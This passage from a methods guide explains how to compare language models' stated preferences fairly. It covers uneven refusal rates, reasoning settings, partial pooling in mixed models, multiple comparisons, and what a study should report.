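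Pairing can break down when models refuse different prompts. Suppose two models have identical preferences over 15 items, and both rate three of the items one point below the average for all 15. If one model refuses to rate those three, its average over the other 12 is 0.25 points higher than the other model's average over all 15, which looks like a difference in preference. Comparing the models only on prompts that both answered restores the cancellation, but the conclusion then covers only those prompts. The methods described earlier for handling refusals apply to the prompts left out.

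Won and colleagues found this kind of imbalance even within one company's models. Through the plain programming interface, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3% of the forced choices, while three other Claude models refused none. Adding a typical AI-agent system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) stopped the refusals but also moved Opus's choice rates by 0.17 on average. Researchers who use such a prompt to equalize refusal rates may therefore change the preferences they want to compare.

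Reasoning settings can change how strong a preference appears. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, reports that models' preferences in direct comparisons were stronger, and varied less across 54 versions of the prompt, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. If one model reasons and the other doesn't, a difference in the strength of their preferences may come entirely from the setting.

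Two models given the same reasoning setting may not reason equally often. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus reasoned on 17.6% of Won and colleagues' prompts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 83.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not accept the setting. On a 0-to-1 index of how one-sided a model's choices were, Haiku scored higher than Opus by 0.43 through the subscription client, 0.19 through the plain interface and 0.12 with reasoning on. The direction of this difference is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the setup. It is safer to compare models under more than one setting and report how often each one reasoned.

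Partial pooling can also distort a comparison when the statistical model treats language models as random. Suppose two models both deviate from the consensus on an item by 0.40 points, but one answered 20 templates and the other five. In the worked example, their estimates shrink to 0.32 and 0.20, so the estimates differ even though the observed deviations are equal. For a comparison of two named models on a named item, it is clearer to treat both models and items as fixed and report the unshrunken difference. Replacing `(1|model)` with `model` in lme4 is not enough, because the model-by-item effects would still shrink.

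Partial pooling is still useful for searching through many comparisons. Eight models and 15 items give 420 pairwise differences on single items, and about 21 of these would be significant at the 5% level if no real differences existed. Even with pooling, a difference found this way needs a test on new templates.

### Reporting a comparison

Many published comparisons leave out the information needed to judge them. Anand examined 227 papers that compared systems using LLM judges and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

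A preference study should report which models, items and templates it crossed, whether the models shared templates, how many replicates it collected, and whether its claim extends to new items and templates. It should also give each model's refusal rate, reasoning setting and client. Variance components are easiest to use when reported as standard deviations in the original units. In the worked example, these are 0.22 rating points for the model-by-template interaction, 0.45 for the three-way interaction and 0.55 for the residual.

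The main result should be the difference between the models, with an interval. For example, a paper could report, "Averaged over five shared templates with three replicates each, model A rated free time 0.80 points higher than model B on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.53)." Readers can't calculate this interval from separate intervals for A and B, because it also depends on how much of the error the models share. If the researchers also release the score for every combination of model, item and template, other people can make paired comparisons that the paper didn't include.
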